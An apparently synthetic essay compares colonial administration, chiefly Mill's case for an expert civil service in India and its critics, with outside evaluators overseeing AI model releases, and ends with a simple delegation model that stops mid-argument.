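# Can expert overseers make powerful actors serve other people's interests? Evidence from colonial administration and AI oversight

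## The question, the four parties and the terms

In expert oversight, an authority appoints trained people to supervise a powerful actor so that it serves others who cannot control it themselves. Governments use it for banks, prisons and drug makers. European empires used it on a much larger scale. A parliament or ministry in Europe appointed officials to govern distant populations, or to supervise the companies and settlers who already did. Conquest, or the threat of it, had put these populations under foreign rule. Their rulers took land, labour and taxes from them, often by violence, and these people could not vote the officials out.

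A similar arrangement now exists for artificial intelligence, where companies and governments ask specialists to test AI systems on behalf of a public that can examine neither the systems nor the firms that build them. Can well-meaning, trained overseers make a powerful actor serve people who cannot examine it themselves, when the overseers know less than they need to and the authority that appointed them has its own interests? Colonial administration is useful evidence because it lasted for centuries, under many different rules for choosing, paying and checking officials, and left extensive records, while the record of AI oversight is still short. Using this evidence does not imply a defense of the empires that produced it.

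### The four parties

Most theories of supervision have fewer than four parties. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, has three: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent. His examples are manager, foreman and worker; government, defence department and contractor; and the economics profession, the thesis adviser and the doctoral student. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, describe a similar structure for regulation: a rule-maker, a firm that has to obey, and intermediaries between them. In its basic version, neither scheme treats the people the rules are meant to protect as a separate party. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2017), in *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes*, add these beneficiaries as a fourth category. They studied private labour standards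 in global supply chains, where the intended beneficiaries are workers and their families, and concluded that it matters whether and how the process includes beneficiaries.

The four parties in this report are the centre, which appoints the overseer and can remove it; the overseer, a trained person or body; the powerful actor, which can help or harm people; and the affected people, whose interests the overseer is meant to serve.

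In an invented district of a nineteenth-century colony, landholders collect rent from the cultivators and pass half of it to the colonial government as tax. The home government (the centre) sends an officer trained in law and the local language to fix the rents for the next twenty years. He is the overseer, the landholders are the powerful actor, and the cultivators are the affected people. In one village the crop fetches about 1,000 rupees in an ordinary year, and the landholder asks for 500 in rent. If the officer fixes the rent at 400, the cultivators keep another 100 rupees. The landholder loses 50 of that, and the officer's own employer loses the other 50 in tax.

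Suppose an AI company wants to release a new model in three weeks. Its leadership (the centre) hires an outside evaluator to find out whether the model would help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The evaluator is the overseer, the model is the powerful actor, and the affected people are the hospital's patients, who will never hear of the test. A bad result would delay the release and cost the company money, and the same leadership decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

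One organisation can hold two of the four roles. An AI company is both the centre and the powerful actor when the evaluator must judge the company's conduct as well as its model's. A chartered trading company that governed territory was the powerful actor in relation to its home parliament and the centre in relation to the officials it sent out.

### Ruling and supervising

The officer who fixes the rents is ruling in the cultivators' name, and they pay what he decides. A commissioner who later tours the province to see whether the officers have fixed fair rents is supervising. He sets no rent himself, and his visit changes nothing unless somebody acts on what he finds. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI between control, which is a capacity to act directly, and oversight, which is monitoring others.

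Ruling and supervising fail in different ways, although histories of empire easily conflate them because one official could do both during a career. A bad ruler does harm through his own decisions, while a bad supervisor fails to stop the harm other people do and may officially approve it. Applying evidence about one job to the other therefore requires care. For example, if a well-trained civil service set moderate rents, that would be weak evidence about whether inspectors could have restrained a service that set extortionate ones. Nearly all AI evaluators are supervisors, so colonial evidence about supervisors matches their work more closely.

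Some jobs combine supervising a system with making the decision. In an Oxford Internet Institute (2026) talk, Johann Laux gave the example of a radiologist or oncologist who checks an AI system's recommendations. He wants people to monitor the system and intervene. A doctor who can set the recommendation aside both supervises the system and decides the patient's treatment.

The timing of oversight also matters. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish checks and balances from accountability. Checks and balances prevent an act by requiring someone else's agreement, as with the American presidential veto. Accountability works after the act by exposing, judging and punishing it, as with impeachment. An evaluator who must consent before a release holds a check. An evaluator who publishes a report a month after release holds neither power,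 because accountability on their definition includes a right to impose sanctions, and the report only informs someone else who may have that right. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* criticizes European regulation for leaving standards bodies to work out what meaningful human oversight is, and repeats an earlier warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

### What an overseer may not know

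The information gap is the difference between what the overseer can find out and what it would need to know to judge the powerful actor's conduct and its effects. The term covers three kinds of ignorance, which need different remedies.

The overseer may lack facts. The landholder knows what the fields yield and the officer does not, so the officer can see that the landholder is asking for 500 rupees without knowing whether that is reasonable. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, calls this hidden information. One of his examples is the planned economy, where each factory knows what it could produce, the planners do not, and the factory has reason to keep quiet because an honest answer would bring a harder target. A landholder has the same reason to claim that the soil is poor. An AI company may likewise know from its own earlier tests where the model behaves badly, and an evaluator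 with three weeks may never hear of those tests.

The overseer may also be unable to see what the powerful actor does, which Arrow calls hidden action. His standard example is a patient who cannot check how diligent the physician has been. Arrow adds that the result must depend partly on something other than the action, since otherwise the overseer could infer the action from the result. In the colonial case, the landholder's men can demand an extra tenth at harvest once the officer has fixed the rent and left. If the village goes hungry in spring, the landholder will blame the rains, and in some years they will be the cause. In the AI case, the company may change the model after the test. If a hospital's network then fails, the failure could also have many other causes.

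Inspection, the overseer's right to check directly, is the usual remedy for hidden action, and it also helps when the overseer lacks facts. How much it helps depends on how much access the overseer has. A third-party audit is an examination by an outside body, often in a single visit, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

But an overseer may see everything and still be unable to judge the effects. Economists study this problem in credence goods, services such as medical treatment or car repair whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even afterwards. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. The researchers could count the bad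 recommendations only because they knew beforehand that the patient needed no treatment. An ordinary patient does not know whether treatment is needed and could not find out by watching the dentist drill.

The officer might watch every stage of a change in land tenure and still not know that it would ruin the tenants' grandchildren, or that it had abolished a customary claim on the village grain store that he had no word for. The evaluator might have all ten thousand lines of a program the model wrote for the hospital and still be unable to tell whether it leaves a way in for an intruder. When an overseer can't understand what it sees because it is less skilled than the system it supervises, the problem is called a capability gap. More access does not by itself close this gap. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems.

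The affected people sometimes have the missing knowledge. Cultivators, for example, know whether they are eating less. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2016), in *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?*, describe a complaints procedure in which workers, together with local unions and campaign groups, start an inquiry and supply information about violations. They add that the channels for taking part are weak, indirect or missing in many schemes of private labour regulation. Even where a channel exists, it is not always enough. The hospital's patients, for example, could report a breach after it had happened, but they could not have found the flaw in the program.

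### Capture, delegation and the trustee

An overseer may know enough and still not use that knowledge for the affected people. Capture means that the overseer comes to serve the actor it oversees. This can happen through bribery, but Tirole, whose model is based on secret favours between supervisor and agent, expects most of these favours to take forms other than money. A supervisor who knows more than the principal can favour the agent by exaggerating how hard the agent worked or understating what the agent could have achieved. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, and that superiors had great trouble getting information from them.

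Even an honest overseer may come to share the powerful actor's view of things. The district officer dines with the landholder because there is nobody else to dine with, and he relies on the landholder's clerk for the village accounts. The AI evaluator has old friends at the company and may want a job there.

The centre can also put pressure on the overseer. If the treasury presses the officer to leave the rent at 500 and he does, the cultivators still pay the extra 100, even though no landholder has captured him. An overseer can be fully independent of the actor it oversees and still be of no use to the affected people, because it answers to a centre with other aims.

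To delegate is to hand a decision to someone who knows more, at the risk that this person wants something different. Grant and Keohane distinguish two ways of understanding it. On the principal–agent view, the person with delegated power is an instrument, and any departure from the principal's wishes counts as failure. On the trustee view, that person has discretion and must perform the duties of the office whether or not those who conferred it like the result. Their example is judges, who are appointed by governments but have a duty to refuse when the government asks them to bend the law. The officer who fixes the rent at 400 against the treasury's wishes has failed as an agent, but as a trustee he may have done exactly what his office required, provided that the office really was a trust for the cultivators and not a revenue department post that was a trust only in name.

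Arrow's account of professional responsibility may help explain why people behave as trustees. He thinks this responsibility rests in good measure on ethics absorbed during training, backed by some formal punishment and more broadly by reputation. It therefore matters how overseers are trained and whose good opinion they want. The officer's reputation is formed among other officers, in the colonial capital and at home, and cultivators have little part in forming it.

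In most delegation, the people who hand over power are also the people it is meant to benefit, as with voters. Under colonial rule these were two different groups, and they are in the evaluator's case too. The economists' term "principal" can refer to either group. Arrow applies it so broadly that the victim of a car crash is the principal of the driver who hit him, though the victim appointed nobody and set no terms. This report therefore calls those who hand over power the "centre" and those it is meant to benefit the "affected people".

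The split explains why people can disagree about whether the same institution is accountable. Grant and Keohane observe that World Bank officials see themselves as answering to their supervisors and to the states that empowered the Bank. Its critics see a body that does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. Both descriptions are accurate. Accountability to the affected, in the strict sense, means that the affected people themselves can question, sanction or remove those who decide for them. Our officer is not accountable in this sense, however many reports he files, because the people he decides for can do none of these things.

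### Compared with what?

Whether the officer has succeeded depends on the alternative. The landholder, left alone, would have taken 500 rupees. Suppose the ministry, ruling directly, would have set one rate for the whole province by letter, and that this came to 450 for the village. Suppose also that the cultivators, had they controlled the decision, would have agreed to pay only 200, towards roads and wells. Then the officer's 400 saves the cultivators 100 rupees compared with no oversight and 50 compared with direct rule by the ministry, but costs them 200 more than if they had made the decision themselves.

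A defender and a critic of colonial officials, or of the evaluator, can thus agree on every figure and reach opposite verdicts. The evaluator's test may well be better for patients than no test, or than leaving the decision to executives with no specialist to consult, and still be much worse for them than a rule that let hospitals refuse the model or sue over the damage.

Comparing oversight with no oversight also assumes that the powerful actor would be there either way, when a respected overseer may help keep it there. If fair-minded officers prolonged foreign rule by making it easier to defend at home, some of the harm it later did should be counted against them. An evaluator's approval could likewise make it easier to defend an AI release that would otherwise have met resistance. This effect is hard to measure, and estimates that leave it out will tend to make the overseer look better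 than it was.

There are three main positions on this question. The first is that good experts are the best protection available to people who cannot yet control those with power over them. Mill gave this view its classic form in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). The second is that experts help only under particular institutional conditions, such as a right of inspection and a career that does not depend on the actor they inspect. The third is that experts, however good, cannot replace power in the hands of the affected people. *Accountability in an unequal world* comes close to this third position. It defends "surrogate accountability" as a second best where the weak cannot sanction the strong, but judges it usually inferior to accountability in which the affected people can impose sanctions themselves.

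These positions lead to different predictions. If results depend on the quality of the experts, better recruits should produce better results even under the same rules. If results depend on the conditions, the same recruits should do well under one set of rules and badly under another. If nothing replaces the power of the affected people, gains should be small or short-lived where they lack it, and should grow when they obtain a vote, a court that will hear them or some other power over the decision-makers. If a reform introduces examinations, higher salaries and inspectors in the same year, its results won't show which of the first two positions is right.

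## Mill's argument for a permanent body of expert administrators, and its critics

The East India Company began as a corporation of merchants and took control of much of India by war and treaty. From 1833 it no longer traded and existed only to govern that territory. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to a minister. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked for the Company since he was seventeen, thought this a serious mistake. He gave his reasons in 1861, in chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government*.

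According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the Commons argued for the change on 12 February 1858 on the grounds that administrative power should always carry responsibility to Parliament, and that the body governing India had none. Mill thought that a minister responsible to Parliament was close to the worst ruler India could have. In England, the people who judge a minister through Parliament are also the people he governs. Mill thought that responsibility to Parliament lost most of its benefit in India, where this was not so. The result would be despotism by twenty million people who knew almost nothing about their subjects, and he saw no reason to prefer that to despotism by a few who knew something.

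### Why the public at home judges badly

Mill argues that English voters had no idea what made Indians prosperous or poor, so a government might ruin an essential Indian interest without their noticing, or serve it well without winning their approval. A master who lacks this knowledge may punish his agents severely, but he will not often punish the right ones. For example, the officer discussed above fixed a village's rent below what the landholder asked. The accounts would show the treasury's loss but not the cultivators' gain, so a ministry that judged him by the accounts would reprimand him.

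An ignorant public would do limited harm if it left India alone, but the English intervened now and then, "almost always in the wrong place". Mill gives two usual causes, one of which was their attachment to their own ideas. Many people in England, meaning no harm, wanted government schools in India to teach the Bible to any pupil who chose it, which seemed perfectly fair to them. Mill thought Indian parents would assume that a government which paid teachers to teach Christianity meant to convert their children, and that no pledge would persuade them otherwise. Irish Catholics kept their children out of schools that might make them Protestants for the same reason.

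The other cause was the settlers, who had friends at home, access to the press and a common language with the voters. Mill thought people who go to a conquered country to make their fortunes need restraint more than anyone else, and sincerely regard any protection of the inhabitants as an injury to themselves. He saw the same pattern among the French in Algeria and the Americans in the lands they had taken from Mexico, and he believed the Spanish crown had earnestly tried and failed to protect its American subjects. The English habit of siding with the individual against the government made matters worse, because the complaints that reached London from India usually came from settlers. Ministers then found it safer to give up a protective measure than to defend it.

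Even a public that wanted justice could make mistakes, because Indian society had its own oppressors and they were the ones who could reach London. A deposed prince could find advocates in Parliament and the newspapers, and so could landholders who resented the state's attempts to protect their tenants, but the tenants found none. The complaints that reach a distant government are therefore a biased sample, and a conscientious government that acts on them will often help the wrong people.

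From this Mill draws the general principle that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, while responsibility to anybody else "is as likely to produce evil as good". He has not quite shown the second part. British campaigners, most of whom had never seen a sugar plantation, pressed Parliament to end the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, against planters who had many allies there. Mill could answer that a stranger can recognise from across an ocean that slavery is wrong, but not that a land settlement is bad. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that outsiders do worst where the harm is hard to see and the people who cause it supply the information.

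### The body Mill wanted

Mill argues that if the home government judges badly, it should make few decisions. He proposes that a "delegated body of a comparatively permanent character" should govern, with the changing ministries keeping only a right of inspection and a veto. He says real good government is impossible under such conditions, so the task is to build a body with as much interest as possible in governing well and as little as possible in governing badly.

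Mill wanted administrators to gain almost nothing from misrule, and he believed that the East India Company's last constitution had come close to achieving this. He also wanted to keep appointments away from ministers, who use them to reward supporters and placate opponents. He thought this mattered more in India, where everything depended on the official himself, than in England, where the people around an unfit official would show him roughly what to do.

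Mill argued that recruits should enter by competitive examination, go out young and start at the bottom. The examination would find able men, and it would also mean that those who gave out the posts rarely had personal ties to those who got them. No outsider should enter at a higher level, because one exception for a man with influential friends would lead many others to seek the same. Promotion should be by merit, and a man fit only for an assistant's work should remain an assistant all his life. Mill thought the Company's one real defect was that any officer who stayed in the service eventually rose.

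Mill made an exception for the Viceroy, who he thought should come from outside the service because every service has its class prejudices and because a stranger has no friends in it to favour. He admired the old arrangement for this reason. The Crown in practice chose the governors, who distributed the best posts and usually had no connections in the local service, whereas most of the directors in London had served in India and had such connections. Mill feared that the entrance examination would lose much of its value if the families that supplied viceroys began to send their sons into the service, since favouritism could then return in promotions.

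Chapter 18 therefore only partly expresses the view that good experts are enough. Mill writes that everything in India depends on the personal qualities of the officials, but most of his safeguards are rules about who appoints and promotes officials and who can make money. Evidence that the same men behaved better under better rules would be consistent with his argument. It would weaken his argument if well-chosen men under his rules still failed the people they governed.

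### Mill's own position

Mill was writing about his former employer, the East India Company. According to *Mill on India* (Moir 1990), he joined its London office in 1823, worked there for thirty-five years and drafted more than 1,700 surviving despatches to India, which he never visited. In 1858 he drafted the Company's petition to Parliament against its abolition and wrote five anonymous pamphlets on the same side. He retired on a pension of £1,500 a year. Vinay Lal, in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos*, complains that biographers and scholars have been reluctant to ask how this career bears on Mill's political thought.

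Mill's Company salary has no bearing on whether his reasoning about distant publics is sound, but it makes him an interested witness on matters of fact, as when he reports that Company rule brought constant improvement and that he knows of only one real defect in its appointments. His father, a senior official in the same office, had also obtained Mill's post for him, through the kind of personal tie that Mill wanted examinations to eliminate. The directors did soon come to value his ability.

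More important, the system Mill praised was not the one he recommended. The Board of Control, which Parliament created in 1784 as a government body, had powers well beyond inspection and a veto. As Moir explains, it could alter the Company's draft despatches before they went out and send its own secret orders on war, peace and diplomacy. How well the Company governed is therefore weak evidence for or against Mill's design. Sharing power also meant that the Company and the Board could each blame the other when something went wrong. In the 1858 petition, Mill argued, fairly, that the government should accept a major share of the blame for any mistakes because the Board had held ultimate responsibility all along.

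Parliament kept a role for experts, as Mill wanted, but gave them a limited veto over the minister instead of giving the minister a veto over them. Under the act of 1858, the minister governed, with a council of fifteen, most of them men with long experience in India. He could generally overrule them, but he needed a majority of those present at a council meeting to spend Indian revenue or deal with patronage.

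### Power held in trust

Mill calls the government of a dependency a moral trust. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had spent years investigating the Company, had famously expressed this idea nearly eighty years earlier, in a speech for Charles James Fox's bill to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's defenders replied that it held its powers by charter and that Parliament had no right to take them.

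In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke accepted the East India Company's charter but denied that it settled the matter. He argued that power over other people is artificial and takes something away from the natural equality of mankind, so whoever holds it must use it ultimately for the benefit of those under it. Such power is a trust in the strict sense, so its holder must account for what he does, and the trust ends if he departs substantially from its purpose. Burke thought Parliament should take the government of India from the Company only if the interests at stake were great and the abuse was great, habitual, and incurable in the Company as it stood. Mill has nothing comparable. He calls rulers who do not even aim at the good of their subjects usurpers, but he does not say who would decide whether this was true of the permanent body, or how it could be dismissed.

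Burke and Mill disagreed most sharply about Parliament. Burke thought the Company must answer to Parliament, which had granted its power and was the only body able to grasp the size of the abuse. Mill thought Parliament could understand very little of it. Burke's speech gives Mill some support, since it complains that the bill's opponents had said nothing about the welfare of Indians and had argued about the gains and losses of politicians in London. A quarrel between the king and his ministers then decided how thirty million people, by Burke's estimate, would be governed. The House of Lords rejected the bill that month after George III let it be known that he would treat its supporters as his enemies.

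Neither Burke nor Mill gave the beneficiaries a way to enforce the trust. In English private law, a beneficiary can take a dishonest trustee to court, and much of the value of a trust depends on this. An Indian cultivator had no such claim against the Company under Burke's doctrine. Parliament, which had granted the Company its power, would have to notice the breach and care about it.

Burke and Mill were closer in their views of the officials themselves. In a passage also printed as *Speech in Commons on India, 1783*, Burke described boys who governed without any social contact or sympathy with Indians and wanted only to make a fortune quickly and leave. Mill feared the same type of man. The lifelong service he favored, in which officials rose slowly from the bottom, would at least keep them in the country long enough to learn something about it.

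### What keeps the experts honest?

Mill rules out responsibility to the governed for the time being, and argues that responsibility to anyone else gives them no security. He relies instead on the officials' professional identity, their having little to gain from misrule, and publicity to restrain the permanent body.

Mill says that career administrators come to tie their own reputation to the success of the country they govern, which a minister who may lose office next month cannot do. Arrow's account of professional ethics supports this plausible claim, but administrators cared mainly about their reputation among fellow officials. Mill himself notes that services have class prejudices, and that the government could never fully suppress the settlers' contempt for Indians among its own younger officers. Officials with those attitudes might admire a colleague for being firm when the cultivators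 thought he was cruel.

Mill also claims that the body has no duty except to the governed and therefore no interests to consider but theirs. But a body whose only duty is to the governed can still have interests of its own. When Mill joined the Company, its larger shareholders elected the directors, and Moir describes the directors as representing the main groups with a stake in its affairs, including the City of London. Even a body with no shareholders has salaries, pensions and its own future to protect. Mill justified foreign rule as preparation for something better, but officials who announced that Indians were ready to govern themselves would have been ending their own careers. The overseer's interests therefore conflict directly with those of the affected people over when its role should end.

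Administrators who profit little from misrule have less reason to plunder, but this gives them no reason to govern well. It also does little to prevent laziness or pressure from the treasury for more revenue. Mill expected the permanent body to act as India's advocate when the home government gave in to settlers or party interests. However, the body could fail to persuade the government, and it depended on that government for its existence.

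Mill's most interesting answer is publicity. He concedes that responsibility to Britain is useful mainly because it forces the rulers to defend themselves in public. In his view, most of the audience need not understand the question as long as a few people do, since one well-informed person's opinion can outweigh that of thousands. But most of the English people who knew India well had served there or had money there, so the independent judges would largely be planters or retired colleagues of the officials they were judging. They would also rely on papers those officials had written. Mill reserves a right of inspection for the central authority but does not say who would inspect, or how the inspectors would learn enough to understand what they saw.

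Mill's own reasoning also counts against the veto. If the public listens to settlers, they can get a minister to block a protective measure as easily as they could get him to repeal one. An ignorant minister does less damage with a veto than with a power to command, because a veto leaves things as they are, but that does little for a tenant who already pays too much.

Mill makes a good case that a permanent body would usually govern better than a minister who knew nothing about India and was busy with other matters. He does much less to show that it would govern honestly over a long period. His best safeguard is to ensure that the people who recruit officials, the people who promote them and the officials' friends are different people. This protects against favouritism inside the service, but hardly at all against interests that the whole service shares.

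### Were some peoples unfit to govern themselves?

Mill holds that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, but he would withhold it in India on the grounds that India was "still at a great distance" from the condition in which representative government works. Without that premise, chapter 18 would be an argument for Indian self-government.

Mill applied a different standard to colonies of European settlers. He thought they should govern themselves and that the highest offices of the empire should be open to their people, because excluding even one person for something he shares with his whole community insults all of them. In the same chapter, he assigns the Indian posts to men sent out from England.

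The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta attacked the premise in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999). As *Tolerant Imperialism* (Tunick, 2006) summarises him, Mehta argues that Mill treated Indian life as provisional, a stage awaiting correction by better-informed guides. In Mehta's view, Mill failed to see that Indians already lived within religions and traditions that gave their lives meaning, and was too sure of his own knowledge to ask. Mehta finds a more respectful attitude in Burke, who told the Commons that Indians had been civilised for ages while the English still lived in the woods.

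Jennifer Pitts argues in *A Turn to Empire* (2005) that Burke and Adam Smith could describe unfamiliar societies without assuming that their members were worse at reasoning than Europeans. Mill, she says, divided peoples roughly into the civilised and the barbarous, and linked a society's backwardness to the immaturity of its members' minds. Some of his language supports her reading. In an 1859 essay, he wrote that barbarians could not be relied on to keep any rules, because their minds were not capable of so great an effort.

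Mill's defenders have a serious reply. Tunick argues that by civilisation Mill meant the rule of law, security of property and enough cooperation to withstand famine and disease, and that none of this required Indians to become English. In 1836 Mill drafted a despatch defending state support for teaching in India's classical languages, against a new policy of spending the money only on English education. He rejected biological explanations of national character, and blamed Irish poverty on the land tenure system when others blamed the Irish themselves. He condemned the floggings and executions that Governor Eyre ordered in Jamaica in 1865. Other defenders add that Mill required a despot to train the people to do without him. *John Stuart Mill and the practice of colonial rule in India* (Williams 2020) portrays Mill as an anxious imperialist who set very demanding conditions and grew much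 more pessimistic after the Crown took over.

This answers the charge that Mill was a crude racist or wanted to stamp out Indian culture, but it does not help much with the oversight problem of who decides when a people is ready to govern itself, and on what evidence. In Mill's scheme the rulers decide, using a test they set themselves and with no deadline. Tunick accepts that Mill was unwilling, for the present, to give Indians a voice in their own government. He suggests in Mill's defence that earlier despots had already taken self-determination away from them. That might justify removing a despot, but it is a poor reason for ruling indefinitely in his place.

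A further objection follows from Mill's own argument, earlier in the same book, that even a good despotism makes people passive and that they learn to handle public business by taking part in it. If he is right, a long apprenticeship under foreign experts would tend to make people unfit to govern themselves, and that unfitness was his justification for the apprenticeship.

The premise also treats two different abilities as one. Even if Mill was right that a people could not run a national parliament, they might still be able to say that the tax collector was robbing them. Chapter 18 makes no place for local councils, courts that would hear cultivators, or a right to petition for an official's removal, all of which would have made the rulers somewhat responsible to the governed without requiring a parliament.

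### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Other objections apply to any rule by experts, even experts from the same nation as the people they govern. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, examined this kind of rule, which he called guardianship, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that a guardian would have to understand which ends are right, be disposed to pursue them, and know how to achieve them. An examination can test, at most, whether a candidate knows how to achieve those ends.

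Technical training also does not cover the hardest part of most decisions. Suppose an engineer can build a canal that will raise the average harvest by a tenth but will probably bring malaria to the village. She can estimate both effects, but whether the extra grain is worth the malaria depends on what matters more to the people living there, and her training gives her no authority on that. Similarly, an AI evaluator can estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital, but that expertise gives him no authority on how large a chance the patients should bear. Dahl concedes that people rely on doctors and pilots, but they do not give these experts the final say over their lives.

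Mill's best reply is that somebody has to make these judgements, and that a Cabinet minister has no more moral wisdom than an administrator and knows much less about local problems such as malaria. Democracies also leave questions of value to judges and central banks, often with good results. The reply works if the only choice is between an expert and a distant politician, but it fails if someone could ask the villagers themselves. Unlike colonial administrators, judges and central banks also work under laws that a legislature elected by the affected people can change.

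The philosopher David Estlund is willing to grant that some people know better than others, which Dahl doubts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argues that this still does not give them a right to rule, and he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A dietician may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it. Estlund holds that authority to coerce people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Mill makes the inference Estlund rejects when he says that despotic rule is as legitimate as any other if it does most to improve the people under it.

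The strongest defence of Mill's step comes from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that a person has authority over others when they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following his directions than by deciding for themselves. Estlund too accepts some authority without consent. If a flight attendant orders an able passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, the passenger is obliged to do it even if he refuses. But the emergency is obvious to everyone present, and the attendant's authority ends with it. A famine might resemble this case for a season, but a twenty-year rent settlement does not. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and many people would put their own government first among them. Even without that exception, somebody must establish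 that the cultivators do better under the officer's directions, and the officer should not be the only judge.

### A kind master

Philip Pettit's objection would hold even if the experts never made a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices, which roughly means without having to take that person's interests and opinions into account. A slave with a gentle master may go years without interference, but he remains a slave because his treatment depends on the master staying gentle, and he must watch the master's moods and flatter him.

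People who depend on an official's goodwill have reason to tell him what he wants to hear, which limits what he can learn from them. Mill observed that foreign rulers find it hard to know whom to trust and tend to rely on the most servile. He treats this as a difficulty of governing foreigners that officials can overcome through ability and hard work. On Pettit's account, the cause is the officials' unchecked power, so abler officials would meet the same flattery as long as they held that power.

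Defenders of the official can point out that the landholder is a master too. Pettit distinguishes domination by private persons from domination by the state, and an officer who limits the rent reduces private domination even while he exercises the state's. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who reject Pettit's definition, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, if Mill's rules of selection and promotion make abuse very unlikely, the cultivators under his officers are nearly as free as people with a formal right of appeal.

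How much this helps Mill depends on how long the good behaviour would last, and his own chapter gives an example of protection that did not last. He believed that the Company's later constitution protected Indians better than any likely replacement would, but Parliament abolished it in a vote in which Indians had no part. If he was right, they lost the best protection they were likely to get because British politicians changed their minds, and they had no way to keep it. Pettit would accept expert bodies, provided the people under them had effective ways to contest their decisions.

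### What no office can collect

Mill thought that distance caused most of the ignorance in colonial government and that long residence could remedy a good part of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to doubt that residence could do this. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which field floods in a wet year or which neighbour repays a loan. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and is often out of date before anyone could report it. Statistics leave it out because they add together things that differ in the ways that matter. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn what they needed to know about the rest of the world from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example, a manufacturer sees a higher price and uses less without having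 to learn the reason for the shortage.

Mill can partly reply that an official who has spent twenty years in a district is closer to local conditions than a minister in London. But the official is still far from the cultivator's field and may have hundreds of villages to look after. Hayek's remedy of relying on prices also has a weakness where some people need protection from others. Prices reflect what people can pay, so a starving family with no money has no effect on the price of grain. Market prices also won't stop the landholder's men from taking an extra tenth at harvest.

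James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, added in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials often reshape the world to fit their records. His opening case is German scientific forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured forests by their timber yield and replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop grew well, but later ones did much worse because clearing the undergrowth had removed what kept the soil fertile. Peasants also lost their grazing, firewood and medicinal plants. Land surveys can similarly change people's rights. If a register lists only the owner of each plot, it omits a widow's customary right to glean after the harvest, and a court that relies on the register will eventually rule that she has no such right.

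Scott thought the worst disasters happened when officials who simplified in this way were also very confident in their plans, could impose them by force, and ruled a society too weak to resist. Colonial governments could use force almost by definition, and conquest had often weakened the societies they ruled. The examinations and long careers Mill favored would not have removed these conditions, and highly trained officials might well have been more confident in their plans.

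Scott recognises that records also protect people. An officer with no survey of the village can't tell a fair rent from an extortionate one, and a tenant whose name is in the register can show a judge the entry when the landholder tries to evict him. It therefore matters who can correct the entries. The widow knows about her gleaning right, and the surveyor could easily learn of it if he had to read the draft register aloud in the village and hear objections before it became final. But she would also need a court that would take her word against his, and chapter 18 does not provide for one.

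## What formal models of delegation and supervision predict

Mill wanted the home government to leave most decisions to people who knew more than it did. He said less about when a government with its own aims would agree to this. Economists have studied that question since the early 1980s using small mathematical models, in which each party knows certain facts and does its best to get the outcome it wants. These models can show what to expect when everyone is competent and pursues their own aims, but they can't show how any real official behaved.

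### An officer, a treasury and a canal

Suppose a colonial government has to set the yearly charge that each village pays for an irrigation canal. If the charge is too low, the canal silts up, and if it is too high, families go short of food. The right charge, t, depends on the village's soil and its distance from the water. It lies between 0 and 100 rupees, so t runs from 0 to 1 when measured in hundreds of rupees. A district officer has surveyed the village and knows t. The treasury, which is the centre in this example, knows only that every value in this range is equally likely.

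The officer wants the villagers to pay exactly t, so they could not hope for a better overseer. The treasury wants t + c, because it keeps any money the canal does not need. If c is 0.1, it wants ten rupees more than the right charge. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual charge and the one it wants, so missing by 20 rupees is four times as bad as missing by 10.

If the treasury lets the officer decide, he sets t, so the villagers lose nothing and the treasury loses c². If the treasury decides without advice, its best choice is the average value of t plus its own margin, or 0.5 + c. By the treasury's own standard, this is too high for some villages and too low for others, and its expected loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. The villagers' expected loss is 1/12 + c², because the treasury's choice also includes its margin.

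The treasury therefore delegates only when c² is below 1/12, or c is below about 0.29. At c = 0.1 it delegates and the villagers lose nothing, while at c = 0.3 it keeps the decision and they lose about 0.17. Near the threshold, the villagers' loss can jump from zero to almost 0.17 if the treasury wants one more rupee per village.

### Why the officer cannot simply tell the treasury

The treasury could also keep the decision and ask the officer for advice. If it believed whatever he said, then with t = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a truthful report would lead to a charge of 0.6, so he would report 0.4 to get the 0.5 he wants. The treasury can work this out and add another ten rupees, and he can respond by reporting a still lower figure, until the treasury can learn nothing from his exact numbers.

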